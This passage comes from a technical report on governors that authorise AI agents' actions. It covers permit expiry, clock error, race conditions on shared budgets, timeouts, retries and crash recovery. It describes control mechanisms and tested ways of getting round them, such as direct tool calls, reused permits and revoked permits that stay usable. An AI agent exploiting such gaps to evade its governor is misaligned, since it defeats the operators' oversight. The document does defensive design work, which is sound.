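Clock error can lengthen this period. Let ε be the largest difference between any machine's clock and the true time. If the governor's clock is ahead by ε, it issues the permit when the true time is 10:00:00 − ε. If the executor's clock is behind by ε, it accepts the permit until the true time is 10:01:00 + ε. The permit then lasts 60 + 2ε seconds, and remains usable for up to 55 + 2ε seconds after a revocation that comes five seconds after issue. If ε is half a second, the permit remains usable for up to 56 seconds after that revocation.

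Santos-Grueiro proved the same bound with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A single-use grant with a window of τ can be used no later than τ + 2ε after issue, and it can remain usable after a revocation until it expires. Between two cloud machines in the same zone, the estimated clock difference was below 0.85 milliseconds, which is negligible beside a 60-second window. However, an executor that loses its network connection may also lose contact with its time server, so its clock can drift while expiry is its only protection against a revoked permit.

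### Short and long validity windows

A short window limits the harm from a revoked permit but causes more outage denials. Suppose the refund waits 20 seconds in a payment queue, and the governor crashes 10 seconds after issuing the permit. With a 5-second window, the permit expires before the executor reaches it and the governor can't issue another, so the customer gets an outage denial. With a 60-second window, the permit is still valid and the refund goes through.

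Let W be the length of the window, D the longest normal delay between issue and use, and R the longest time for which the shop will tolerate a revoked permit remaining usable. Clock error can shorten the window by up to 2ε, so a permit reliably survives the delay only if:

W ≥ D + 2ε

In the worst case, the manager revokes the permit immediately after its issue, and a disconnected executor can use it for W + 2ε. The shop's limit therefore requires:

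W ≤ R − 2ε

Both conditions can hold only if D + 4ε ≤ R. With a delay of 20 seconds, a clock error of half a second and a tolerance of 30 seconds, any window from 21 to 29 seconds works. If the shop tolerates only 10 seconds, no window works, so it has to shorten its queue or make the executor ask for current revocations before each payment. An executor that has to ask must refuse even a valid permit whenever it can't get an answer.

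Santos-Grueiro's measurements show how much the delay between issuing a grant and using it depends on the client. On a desktop computer where sixteen workers shared one client process, the median delay was 342 milliseconds. When each worker updated a different record, 0.13% of attempts finished within a 100-millisecond window, 98.69% within a one-second window, and all within a ten-second window. On two cloud machines, with a separate process for each worker, 96.75% finished within 100 milliseconds. An operator should measure this delay before choosing a window, because a slow client can make a short window useless even when the governor is working. The tests did not include an outage of the service that issues grants.

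Wang's recovery tests use passes that last five minutes. This leaves time to restart a crashed process and finish the work, but a gate that can't receive revocations could accept a revoked pass for almost the full five minutes.

### The record of used permits

The single-use check depends on the record of used permits. If the executor can't read that record, it can't tell whether somebody has already used a genuine, current permit, so it must refuse. This refusal is an outage denial, even though the governor is working and has approved the refund.

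Wang's gate refuses in this case. It also refuses when the database fails while saving the mark, although the mark may have been saved. The permit may then count as used, but no payment has gone out, and the customer has to wait for a new permit.

All executors that accept the same permit must share one record. Wang notes that if two regions keep separate records, each can accept a copy of the same permit. A shared record prevents this but adds another network connection that can fail. The governor could instead name one executor in each permit, so that each executor needs only its own record. The refund would then have to wait if that executor was down.

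Designers must also decide what the record identifies. Fatmi uses the action hash, which blocks every repetition of an identical action. If the shop gives a customer a $10 credit in March and another in April, the executor refuses the second unless the standard form includes something that distinguishes them, such as a request number. Wang uses a unique number for each pass, which allows the April credit. But if the governor issues two permits for the same refund before the executor uses either, both can succeed.

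*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* avoids both problems by giving each operation a key that is independent of the permit's identifier. Two permits for one refund then share a slot, while the April credit has its own. The software must keep the same key when it retries an operation and use a new key for each new operation.

Whether the executor records permit numbers or operation keys also determines how long it must keep the record. It can delete a permit's number once the permit's validity window and the possible clock error have passed, because it would reject the expired permit anyway. It must keep an operation's key for as long as anyone could obtain a new permit for the same operation.

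Fatmi's preprint defines the mark for used actions in two ways. In one passage, the mark means that the governor has reached a final decision about the action, and in another, that the action has already run. Only the second definition works with the preprint's execution rule, which lets an action run only if it has a PERMIT and no mark. Under the first, a PERMIT would set the mark, so no action could run.

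### The gap between decision and effect

A permit proves that the governor approved the refund a moment ago, but the facts may have changed since. Checking again just before acting leaves less time for a change but doesn't rule one out. Santos-Grueiro tested this on three services by withdrawing the authority for an action after a successful check. In all three, a version that rechecked the resource before acting still went ahead, while the versions that checked the authority and made the change in one indivisible step refused.

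The gap is harder to see when two different actions affect the same limit. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, give the example of a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has spent 9. One agent tries to transfer 1 credit from Alice's account while another tries to transfer 1 credit from Bob's. Each check passes because 9 + 1 is within the limit, so both transfers go ahead and the team has spent 11. A database that looks only for conflicting changes to accounts does not detect the conflict, because the transfers change different accounts.

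Signed permits don't prevent this by themselves. Suppose the shop has refunded $1,850 of its $2,000 daily limit when two agents each propose a refund of $120. Either refund alone would bring the total to $1,970, so the governor issues two permits. The permits have different hashes and numbers, and both are current and unused, but the two refunds together bring the total to $2,090. Fatmi's design allows this error because the governor doesn't change the state when it evaluates an action, and the software updates totals only after a PERMIT. Comparing the digest of the state would catch the second refund only if the digest included the daily total and the executor updated that total in the same step as the comparison. As the sixteen workers showed, such a digest would also cause many unnecessary refusals.

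### How MasuGate closes the gap

Peng and Wu built MasuGate, a system that decides on an action and carries it out as one step. Before evaluating a request, MasuGate works out which shared facts the policy will read and which the action will change, such as the research team's budget. It locks those facts and evaluates the policy. If the policy allows the action, MasuGate carries it out and updates the budget before releasing the lock. Actions that depend on other budgets can run at the same time. The agent receives the result of the action but never a reusable permission, so it cannot act on an old permission after the facts have changed.

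They call the property that MasuGate guarantees policy-state serializability. There must be some order in which the same actions could have run one at a time, with the same decisions and results. If Sᵢ is the state just before action i in that order, the decision dᵢ must be the one that the policy gives for Sᵢ. The next state is then:

- Sᵢ₊₁ = the state after the action's effect, if dᵢ is "allow"
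- Sᵢ₊₁ = Sᵢ, if dᵢ is "deny"

No such order exists for the two transfers. Whichever came first would raise the total to 10, and the policy would deny the other.

Peng and Wu tested MasuGate with a PostgreSQL database. In the smaller test, two transfers compete for a budget with room for one. In the larger test, 256 transfers compete for a budget with room for 50, and the figures are averages over five runs.

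| Method | Transfers completed, room for 1 | Transfers completed, room for 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Check, then act, without coordination | 2 | 79.4 |
| Cedar, a policy engine, with the total supplied by the caller | 2 | 80.8 |
| One lock for the whole system | 1 | 50 |
| Rules written into the database transaction | 1 | 50 |
| MasuGate | 1 | 50 |

Cedar's result reflects how the experiment connected it. Cedar evaluated each request correctly against the total it received, but that total could go out of date before the transfer went through.

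The two simpler remedies in the table were as accurate as MasuGate, so the case for MasuGate depends on its speed and how easily people can change the rules. With 16 separate budgets and 10 milliseconds of work per transfer, MasuGate completed 86.4 transfers per second, against 52.7 for a single lock. With no added work, it reached only 87% of the single lock's speed. Database transactions with built-in rules were about as fast as MasuGate or slightly faster, but each policy change required editing trusted code. Five sample policy changes required changing 22 lines of trusted code with that approach, compared with 4 lines of trusted code and 18 lines of policy text with MasuGate.

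Another test simulated 256 purchases, some needing a person's approval, by agents that shared budgets and stock. On average, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit completed 71.6 purchases, 59.0 of them valid. Omnigent, another governance tool, completed 107.6, 66.2 of them valid, and MasuGate completed 70.6, all valid. The Microsoft toolkit's own cost control kept every agent within its daily limit, but its decisions about team budgets and stock became outdated before the purchases went through.

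These results are good evidence that the error can occur and that MasuGate prevents it in a database. They don't show how often it occurs in practice. The purchases followed a script without a language model, and Peng and Wu directed half of them at the same few teams and items to create conflicts. The guarantee also fails if an administrator or another program changes the budget without going through MasuGate.

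The shop's refund also involves a payment company that is outside the shop's database and can't take part in its transactions. Peng and Wu leave such cases to future work, but outline an approach based on reservations. The governor would reserve $120 of the daily limit when it issued the first permit, raising the committed total to $1,970. The second refund would no longer fit and have to wait for a manager. When the payment company reported the outcome, the shop would count the $120 as spent or release it. If the outcome was unknown, the amount would stay reserved. The governor should also keep an unused permit's reservation until the window and the possible clock error have passed, because a disconnected executor might still use the permit. MasuGate already uses reservations within its own database, and in a test with delayed approvals, these reservations kept every approval valid until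 the action could run.

### Faramesh's misuse tests and coverage figure

Fatmi tested Faramesh's permits by trying to misuse them. The attempts included calling the tool directly, reaching it through a different client library, and presenting an old permit with a new action, as in the $1,200 example. Fatmi made 10,000 attempts of each kind, and none succeeded. Another 50,000 attempts to act under an outdated policy also failed, and a million copies of one request, sent by 64 workers, never made the action execute twice.

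These results support the basic design, but repeating the same attack 10,000 times against a deterministic check adds little evidence beyond the first few attempts. The governor and the executor ran on one machine, so the tests don't cover a disconnected executor or clocks that are out of sync. The table of attacks doesn't include a revoked permit. The million copies all had the same hash, so they don't test two different refunds that together exceed a limit.

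The preprint also reports a "coverage" figure that conflicts with these results:

Coverage = 1 − (executions without a valid permit ÷ all execution attempts)

Fatmi reports coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation. By this formula, about 7 in every 10,000 attempts led to an execution without a valid permit. If misuse succeeded at that rate, the chance of seeing no successes in 10,000 attempts would be less than one in a thousand.

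Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test program introduced deliberately. With deliberate bypass attempts enabled, coverage falls to 0.9987, which Fatmi attributes to attempts that never received a permit. But an executor should refuse all of these requests, and since a refused request is not an execution, it should not lower coverage.

The most likely explanation is that the test program counted refused attempts as if they had run. Coverage would then measure how many requests arrived with a valid permit, which depends on how many bad requests the tester chose to send. The executor may instead have run some actions without permission, and a reader can't rule this out because the preprint doesn't give the number of executions behind the figure. A later section defines coverage as the share of actions with external effects that the governor evaluated. Under that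 definition also, any figure below 1 means some actions took effect without a decision.

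## Timeouts and late answers

When the shop's wrapper sends the $120 refund to the governor, it starts a timer. If the timer runs out before an answer arrives, the wrapper reports an outage denial and the customer has to wait for her money. The operator chooses the timer's length, called the waiting limit.

### Choosing a waiting limit

A long limit wastes time when no answer is coming. If the network has lost the request or the reply, the call will fail however long the caller waits, according to AWS's *REL05-BP05 Set client timeouts*. With a 30-second limit, the wrapper would wait 30 seconds after a lost message before it could ask again. It would also hold memory and a connection while it waited, and many waiting callers can exhaust both.

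A short time limit causes false timeouts, in which the caller stops waiting for a governor that was about to answer. Each one is an unnecessary outage denial, and if the caller retries, it adds to the governor's load.

Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes how the company's engineers set timeouts. They choose an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and set the limit to the time within which the service answers the other 99.9% of requests (the 99.9th percentile). They allow extra time if the network is slow. They also do so if nearly all answers take about the same time, because a small slowdown would otherwise push most requests past the limit.

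The measured times must include everything the timer covers. One Amazon system had a timeout of about 20 milliseconds, which worked well except just after deployments. The timer also covered setting up a secure connection, which took longer than 20 milliseconds on a new server. The engineers fixed this by opening connections before the server received traffic.

Fatmi's measurements are not detailed enough for this method. The prototype governor had a median response time of 2.24 milliseconds and a 95th percentile of 9.61 milliseconds on one Apple M1 computer with 256 policies. A limit of 9.61 milliseconds would cause false timeouts on 5% of requests, and Fatmi reports no higher percentile.

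The preprint's throughput figure suggests that some answers may take much longer. One worker handled 7,800 actions per minute, or one every 7.7 milliseconds on average. Half of the decisions took at most 2.24 milliseconds, and the next 45% at most 9.61. If the worker did nothing but make decisions, the slowest 5% must have averaged at least x milliseconds, where:

0.5 × 2.24 + 0.45 × 9.61 + 0.05x = 7.7

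This gives x ≈ 45 milliseconds. The figure is only an estimate, because the worker may have spent time on other tasks, but it is a reason not to set the limit just above 9.61 milliseconds.

The benchmark also leaves out network delay and the time needed to fetch facts from other machines. Fatmi recommends that the evaluation make no network calls and that other software gather approvals and similar facts beforehand. Evaluation times then vary less, but if the gathering starts only when the request arrives, the caller has to wait for it too. For a governor of this kind on a local network, a timeout of 100 milliseconds would be a reasonable first guess, which the operator should replace after measuring real traffic.

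### Governors that call a language model

A governor that uses a language model to judge each action is far slower. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes one built into the kernel (the most privileged part) of an experimental operating system. It checks the calls that agents make through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Its fixed rules and logging take 11.3 microseconds per call. A language model then processes the call, and the governor compares the model's scores for two one-word answers, such as "Safe" and "Dangerous".

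In Son's own tests, this step took between 332 and 556 milliseconds, depending on the model. Llama Guard 3, a safety model that writes out its verdict, took between 851 and 1,142 milliseconds on the same computer.

Request length also affects how long a check takes. One model took 358 milliseconds per check in the main test but averaged 2.6 seconds inside Son's operating system, which processed longer prompts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A fixed one-second limit could therefore leave enough time to check short requests but time out on long ones every time. Son ran 150 checks per model in the main test, too few to estimate a 99.9th percentile.

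The first version of Son's paper said the model's check took 65 milliseconds, but that was the time to process a single token. Son has since corrected the figure. An operator who set a 100-millisecond limit based on it would have denied practically every call.

A time limit is harder to choose when a governor uses a model in two stages, as some do. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a model decides whether riskier actions may run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says the mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans on 14 August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast check first produces a single yes or no, and the model reasons at length only about actions that check has flagged. The agent can read files, and edit those within the project, without calling the model,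 so routine work does not have to wait for it.

On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the fast check wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the slower reasoning stage reduced this to 0.4%. If a timeout always cut off the reasoning, the share of harmless actions blocked would return to 8.5%. This wouldn't show up in the median response time, because most actions need only the fast check, so the operator has to set the timeout from the response times of the slower stage.

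### Outage denials over a whole task

A rate of 0.1% may sound negligible, but an agent's task can involve many actions. Let p be the chance that one action meets an outage denial, and n the number of actions in the task. Each action avoids a denial with probability 1 − p. If the actions are independent, all n avoid one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one outage denial is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

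| Chance per action | 10 actions | 50 actions | 200 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 22% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

The bottom row shows that with a limit at Fatmi's 95th percentile, nearly every 50-action task would have at least one action denied.

An operator can also work backwards from a target. To keep outage denials to at most 1% of 50-action tasks, p must be at most about 0.02%, so the operator has to set the limit at the 99.98th percentile of response times. Only one response in 5,000 is slower than that, so estimating this percentile takes tens of thousands of measurements.

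The formula assumes that timeouts are independent, which may be roughly true of brief random delays. During an outage, they occur together. Suppose the governor is unavailable for 0.1% of a 30-day month, in a single 43-minute outage, and each task performs 50 actions in two minutes. Only about 0.1% of tasks overlap with the outage, far fewer than the 4.9% in the table, but most of them have many or all of their actions denied. The average number of denials per task is the same in both cases.

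A quick retry helps most when failures are independent. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of failing, two in a row fail only once in a million. But during a 43-minute outage, a retry one second later will almost certainly fail. A retry is just as useless if the request itself is slow to evaluate, as with a very long prompt.

Rules that count denials can also misfire during an outage. Claude Code's auto mode stops the agent and asks the user after three denials in a row or twenty in total, and ends the process if there is no user to ask. The rule is meant for agents that keep attempting forbidden actions. If a similar rule also counted denials caused by timeouts, an outage would stop every busy agent within moments. This risk is easy to miss if timeouts are assumed to be independent, because at a rate of 0.1% any three given requests in a row would all time out only once in a billion. The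 rule should count only policy denials.

### A PERMIT that arrives too late

Suppose the wrapper waits 100 milliseconds for a decision on the $120 refund, and the governor's PERMIT arrives after 140 milliseconds. By then the wrapper has reported an outage denial, and the agent may have offered the customer store credit instead. If the wrapper acted on the late PERMIT, the customer could receive both. The executor's single-use check would not prevent this, because the refund and the credit are different actions.

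A late answer can also be matched to the wrong request. If the wrapper reuses the same connection for its next question, a carelessly written wrapper may read the late PERMIT as the answer to that question. If that question concerned a $1,200 refund, the wrapper would treat the refund as approved, and the executor would pay it unless it checked the action hash itself.

The wrapper can prevent both errors by giving every attempt its own request number, which the governor copies into the signed permit.

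| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The wrapper marks request 17 as open and sends it with the refund |
| 100 ms | The wrapper marks request 17 as timed out and reports an outage denial |
| 130 ms | The governor decides PERMIT, logs it and sends a permit containing the number 17 |
| 140 ms | The wrapper receives the permit, finds that request 17 is no longer open, discards the permit and logs its arrival |

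If the answer arrives very close to 100 milliseconds, one part of the wrapper may accept it while another reports a timeout. The wrapper therefore has to change the status from "open" in one indivisible step, so that either the answer or the timeout takes effect, but not both. Fatmi's governor uses this technique so that simultaneous copies of a request all receive the same decision.

The request number must stay outside the action hash, or every retry would look like a new action. It differs from the operation key described earlier, which stays the same across retries so that two permits for one refund cannot lead to two payments.

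The permit's expiry limits the damage if the wrapper fails to discard a late permit. It cannot replace the request number, because a permit with a 60-second validity window is still valid when it arrives after 140 milliseconds. The window should start when the wrapper sends the request. If it started when the governor decided, a governor that froze for ten minutes and then resumed would approve an abandoned request with a permit valid for another minute.

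After the late PERMIT, the logs have different entries for request 17: a PERMIT in the governor's log and an outage denial in the wrapper's. Both entries are correct. An auditor can match them by request number, even if the two machines' clocks differ, and then check whether the executor did anything.

| Governor's log | Wrapper's log | Executor's log | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERMIT | Outage denial, then a late PERMIT discarded | No payment | The answer came too late |
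| PERMIT | Outage denial, no later message | No payment | The network lost the reply |
| No entry | Outage denial | No payment | The request never arrived, or the governor failed before logging a decision |
| PERMIT | Outage denial | Payment under request 17 | Something used a permit that the wrapper should have discarded |

Only the last row is a safety failure. The auditing software should add its explanation as a new entry and leave the original entries alone, since altering them would destroy the evidence.

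Late answers also help the operator set the limit. If the wrapper stops measuring at 100 milliseconds, the operator cannot tell how late the answers were. If it logs when each late answer arrives, the operator may find that most arrive by 150 milliseconds, and that a slightly longer limit would avoid most of the denials.

### Retries, backoff and circuit breakers

Repeating a question to the governor is safe, but it adds to the governor's work. Amazon calls retries "selfish", because the caller takes more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success. Retries do little harm when failures are rare, but they make an overload worse. The usual remedy is exponential backoff, in which the caller waits longer after each failure, up to a maximum. The wrapper might wait 200 milliseconds after the first timeout and 400 after the second. With three attempts of 100 milliseconds each, the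 agent would receive an outage denial within 900 milliseconds.

Backoff alone does not help if a thousand callers fail together, wait the same length of time and retry simultaneously. Amazon's engineers therefore add jitter, a random variation in the wait, to spread out the retries.

They also prefer to retry in only one layer of the software. If five layers each make three attempts, one request at the top can become 3⁵ = 243 requests at the bottom. An AI agent may add another layer by proposing the refund again after the wrapper has given up. The wrapper should therefore count attempts by operation key, so that a new proposal for the same refund does not restart the count.

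A circuit breaker is a switch in the caller's software that stops calls to a failing service. It might open when half of the last 20 requests have failed. While it is open, the wrapper refuses every action immediately, without contacting the governor. After a pause, the wrapper sends a trial request, and if the governor answers, the breaker closes and normal calls resume.

A circuit breaker on calls to the governor must return an outage denial while it is open. Programmers often set a fallback value for this state, and if that value is PERMIT, the wrapper lets every action through during the outage.

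Amazon warns that circuit breakers are hard to test, because they give a system two modes of behavior, and that they can lengthen recovery considerably. A breaker that opens when half of all requests fail also rejects the half that would have succeeded. Amazon prefers to limit only retries, so first attempts still go through. Each caller has a stock of tokens and uses one for every retry. When the tokens run out, the caller can retry only at a fixed rate. AWS's client libraries now combine backoff, jitter and a retry quota by default, according to AWS's *Retry behavior*.

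### How retries keep a recovered governor overloaded

Retries can keep a service overloaded after the original fault has gone, a condition known as a metastable failure. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 700. A temporary fault cuts its capacity to 600, so requests begin to time out, and retries double the load to 1,400. When capacity returns to 1,000, the load is still 1,400, so requests keep timing out and callers keep retrying.

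Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them. Most of the outages with a reported length lasted hours, and the longest lasted more than three days. The reports varied in detail, so the researchers sometimes had to judge whether a failure was metastable. None of the services was a governor for AI agents, but a governor with a queue, impatient callers and retries has all the conditions for this kind of failure.

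*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that handles 10 requests per second and normally receives 5. Callers wait five seconds and retry up to five times. The load rises to 15 requests per second for ten minutes and then returns to 5. The server recovers if its queue has room for 35 requests, but with room for 150 it stays overloaded for the remaining 30 minutes of the simulation.

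The length of the wait probably explains the difference. A request at the back of a queue of 150 waits 15 seconds, so its caller gives up ten seconds before the server reaches it. The server then produces answers that nobody will use, while the callers resend their requests. In a queue of 35, the wait is at most 3.5 seconds, so the answer arrives in time. The queue should therefore hold fewer than C × T requests, where C is the number of requests the governor can handle per second and T is the callers' waiting limit in seconds. At Fatmi's 130 actions per second and a 100-millisecond limit, that means fewer than 13 requests.

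The wrapper can also send its remaining wait time with each request, so the governor can skip any request whose caller has stopped waiting. This saves work and prevents most late PERMITs.

Huang and colleagues give a condition under which a metastable failure cannot occur. If each caller retries at most r times, and overload does not slow the governor's own work, the normal load must stay below:

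C ÷ (1 + r)

With two retries, a governor that can handle 130 actions per second is safe below about 43 per second. With no cap on retries, no load is safe. The server that Isaacs and colleagues simulated was safe only below 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 requests per second, but normally received 5. It still recovered with the shorter queue, so a system above the threshold is at risk but will not always fail.

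Once a metastable failure has begun, repairing the original fault is not enough to end it. In more than half of the cases Huang and colleagues studied, engineers reduced the load directly, for instance by dropping requests. A governor can safely drop requests because callers treat a dropped request as an outage denial. The operator then has to readmit requests gradually, including any backlog of held actions.

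### Governed MCP's single queue

Son's governor denies every tool call when its language model is unavailable, whether because it isn't loaded, its working memory is full or the software has detected a deadlock. The model must check every call, so even harmless ones are blocked until it is available.

Falling back on the fixed rules would keep the agents working but weaken their protection. On 101 tool calls that Son had labelled as dangerous or benign, the full governor caught 30 of the 37 dangerous ones, compared with 10 without the model. An operator might accept a weaker check for actions that can do little harm, but not for every action.

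Son states that the governor logs every decision, but the published algorithm returns DENY without writing a log entry when the model is unavailable. An implementation that followed the algorithm exactly would leave no record of these denials, so an auditor could not reconcile the logs after an outage.

A working model can still answer late when it is busy. It can check only one call at a time, or about 2.8 per second with the 358-millisecond model, and calls wait in a single first-in-first-out queue. One of Son's example rate limits allows an agent ten web requests per second. If an agent sent that many in parallel, the queue would grow by about seven calls every second. After ten seconds, about 72 calls would be waiting, and a new call from any other agent would take about 26 seconds to reach the front.

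Son acknowledges that a busy agent with little trust can delay decisions for a highly trusted one, but notes that it cannot block them forever, because every call eventually reaches the front of the queue. That is true only if the caller keeps waiting. With a five-second limit, the trusted agent would give up long before its turn, so the delay would amount to a denial.

Son suggests a queue that gives trusted agents priority and limits their wait. Son has not built one, and leaves tests with many agents to future work. The governor could instead keep a separate queue for each agent and take one call from each in turn. A quiet agent would then wait behind about one call from each other agent, even if one of them had sent many.

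## Crashes and restarts

Unlike a slow governor, which still has the $120 refund in its queue, a crashed one loses everything it held in memory. A governor or executor that restarts has only what it wrote to disk, and its safe next steps depend on how far the refund had got.

### Five points at which a crash can happen

| Crash | What the records hold on restart | Safe action | Error of a naive restart |
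|---|---|---|---|
| The governor crashes before it decides | No decision, perhaps a note that evaluation had begun | Evaluate when the caller asks again | Leaves the note in place, so later callers wait for a result that never comes |
| The governor decides PERMIT but crashes before recording it | The same, because the decision existed only in memory | Evaluate again under the current rules and state | If the governor had sent the permit before recording, a permit would exist that the log does not contain |
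| The governor records PERMIT but crashes before replying | PERMIT in the governor's log, an outage denial in the wrapper's log | Reuse the decision only if the rules, the facts and the validity window still allow it; otherwise evaluate again | Counts the $120 as paid because the log contains a PERMIT |
| The governor or the executor crashes after the permit goes out but before the payment | PERMIT in the log, no mark of use | Let the executor check the permit as usual, and let it expire before issuing another | Issues another permit while the old one is valid, so the executor may pay twice |
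| The executor pays but crashes before marking the permit as used | PERMIT in the log, no mark of use, $120 gone | Ask the payment company, or resend with a label that makes a repeat harmless | Finds an unused permit and pays again |

If the governor crashes before it records its decision, it can repeat the evaluation after restarting, because evaluation has no side effects. Recovery doesn't depend on whether the lost decision was a PERMIT or a DENY. This holds only if the governor waits for the disk to confirm the record before it sends the permit. Operating systems often hold writes in memory for a while, so a power failure can erase a record that the program treated as saved.

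Fatmi measured a median of 0.71 milliseconds to record a decision once it was made. At a full load of 130 decisions per second, recording takes about 92 milliseconds of every second, so a crash at a random moment has roughly a 9% chance of interrupting a record.

Each record in Fatmi's log contains the hash of the record before it. Recomputing these hashes doesn't reveal a deletion at the end of the log, because the remaining records still form a valid chain, although Fatmi claims that it reveals any deletion. If a power failure erases the last three records, the log passes the check, but permits from those three decisions may still be in use. The operator can find the gap by comparing the governor's log with the executors' records, provided each permit contains the sequence number of its decision.

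Once the governor has recorded a PERMIT, its log can't show whether the customer has received her refund. The entry is the same whether the reply was lost, the permit is waiting in a queue or the payment has gone through. Fatmi deliberately leaves executions out of the log so that it proves only what the governor decided. A governor that rebuilt its refund history from this log would treat every permitted refund as paid. It would then apply the shop's rule against double refunds and refuse a customer who had never received anything.

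### Faramesh's record of each action

Fatmi's governor keeps an entry for each action hash, and the entry moves through three states:

NONE → PENDING → FINAL(decision)

NONE means no evaluation has begun, PENDING means one is in progress, and FINAL means the governor has reached a decision. The change to FINAL is a compare-and-swap, an indivisible step that replaces a value only if it still matches an expected value, so only one worker can finalise the refund. Any worker that finds the entry PENDING waits and then returns the same decision as the others.

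In Fatmi's duplicate test, described earlier, none of the 1,000,000 requests from 64 workers led to a second execution, and all of them received a consistent decision. Fatmi reports no crash during the test. The preprint's standard workload includes missing context in 1% of cases and timeouts in 0.5%, but neither fault requires a process to crash. The result is therefore good evidence about simultaneous requests, but not about what happens when a worker stops between PENDING and FINAL.

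### A crash in PENDING

If a worker marks the refund as PENDING and then dies, no process is left to change the entry to FINAL. Every later request for the refund finds PENDING and waits. With a 100-millisecond limit, each request times out and gets an outage denial, even a month later. The operator may not notice, because the governor answers all other requests normally and the overall error rate barely changes.

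The worker's claim on the entry therefore needs an expiry time, after which another worker may take over. With the retry schedule described earlier, the wrapper's three attempts start at 0, 300 and 800 milliseconds. If claims expire after 500 milliseconds and another worker is running, the third attempt succeeds. A shorter expiry would also be safe, because evaluating the refund twice does no harm, but it would add load to a busy governor.

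A worker whose claim has expired may be slow rather than dead. Suppose it decides PERMIT at 10:00 but freezes before writing the result. The shop tightens its rules at 10:01, and another worker takes over the refund and starts evaluating it under the new rules. The first worker then resumes, finds the entry still PENDING and finalises a PERMIT under the old rules. The compare-and-swap allows this because the entry still holds the expected value, PENDING. Each claim should therefore have its own attempt number, and a worker should be able to finalise an entry only if the entry still carries the number from that worker's claim.

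The attempt number also lets the governor limit retries of a request that crashes it every time. Without a limit, each worker that took over the request would crash too. After three failed attempts, the governor can stop evaluating the request, return an outage denial and alert the operator.

Google Cloud (2026) reports a failure of this general type on 27 February 2026, when a configuration change affected the safety filter behind all of Google's Gemini language models. Certain requests then triggered code that disrupted the filter and reduced its capacity. Customers received errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes, until engineers had reversed the change and added capacity. Those who paid per use mostly received "429 Resource Exhausted", while those with reserved capacity received "503 Service Unavailable". An agent that receives a 429 may conclude that it has exceeded its own limit, and so mistake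 the outage for a policy denial.

An expiry meant for crashed workers must not apply to deferred actions. In Fatmi's design, callers can also wait on an entry while a manager decides whether to approve the action, which may take hours. The ledger needs a separate state for entries awaiting approval, or the governor will treat the manager's delay as a crash.

### An outage denial stored as FINAL

Fatmi's fail-secure rule turns a failed evaluation into a DENY. If the governor stores that DENY as FINAL, it gives the same answer to every later request for the refund, even after the fault is gone. The fault rates in Fatmi's standard workload of 10,000 actions imply about 150 failed evaluations, and a governor that stored each resulting DENY as FINAL would refuse those actions permanently.

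Fatmi's rule lets the governor reuse a decision as long as the policy version and the relevant state have not changed. Both may be unchanged after an outage, so the rule could let the governor reuse a DENY that it issued because of the outage. The governor should therefore never store an outage denial as a reusable decision.

A stored PERMIT can also block the refund. If the permit expires at 10:01 and the governor returns the stored permit when the customer asks again at 10:05, the executor refuses it. Fatmi requires a new evaluation after a permit expires, but the published sequence of states has no transition out of FINAL.

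The following pseudocode deals with both hazards:

```
decide(action, key):
    attempt = claim(key)
    if attempt is none:
        return wait_for_result(key, time_limit)

    try:
        decision = evaluate(action, policy, state)
    on any error:
        release(key, attempt)
        return OUTAGE

    if finalise(key, attempt, decision) succeeds:
        return decision
    return OUTAGE
```

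A claim succeeds if the entry is NONE, if an earlier claim has expired, or if a FINAL decision no longer applies because the rules or state have changed or its validity window has ended. After an ordinary error, the worker releases the entry by returning it to NONE. After a crash, the worker cannot release the entry, so it stays claimed until the claim expires. A caller that times out while waiting for another worker receives an outage denial, which the ledger does not store.

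Reopening a FINAL entry can produce a new permit while an old one is still valid. The executor's record of operation keys, described earlier, stops the two permits from leading to two payments.

### Payments with an unknown outcome

A crash is hardest to recover from when it stops the executor around the moment of payment. The executor described earlier marks the permit as used and then sends the payment. If it restarts and finds the mark but no result, it may have crashed before sending, the request may have been lost, or the customer may already have her money.

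Neither order of the two steps guarantees exactly one payment. Paying first risks a second payment, and marking first can leave the customer unpaid. The shop can't combine the steps into one because the payment company can't take part in the shop's database transactions.

The default-deny rule determines whether an action may start, so it can't resolve a refund that may already have finished. If the shop records a denial although the money has gone out, its accounts are wrong, and an agent may also offer the customer $120 of store credit. A plain retry pays the customer twice if the original payment succeeded.

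The executor has to ask the payment company what happened. If the company has a record of the refund, the executor can log it as paid. If it has no record, the refund may go through later, because the request could still be travelling through the network or waiting in the company's queue.

An idempotency key, a label the executor attaches to the payment, makes it safe to send the request again. The payment company stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the company returns the stored result without paying again. This works only if the company supports such keys and keeps them long enough. If it deletes them after a day, a later retry pays the customer again.

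The executor must use the same key after a restart. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for a call that reserves part of a customer's usage quota, describes an operation identifier that guarantees that retries are idempotent. For busy services, the page recommends building it from the current time and a UUID (a long identifier that is practically never repeated). If the executor built a new identifier after restarting, the other system would treat the retry as a new operation, so the executor must save the identifier to disk before it sends the request.

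For related calls, Google Cloud's *Package google.api.servicecontrol.v1* recommends a version 5 UUID when the caller derives the operation from existing information and needs to detect duplicates. Software computes this UUID from a name, so the same name always gives the same UUID. If the shop used the order number and the refund's request number as the name, a restarted executor could recompute the key even after losing its disk.

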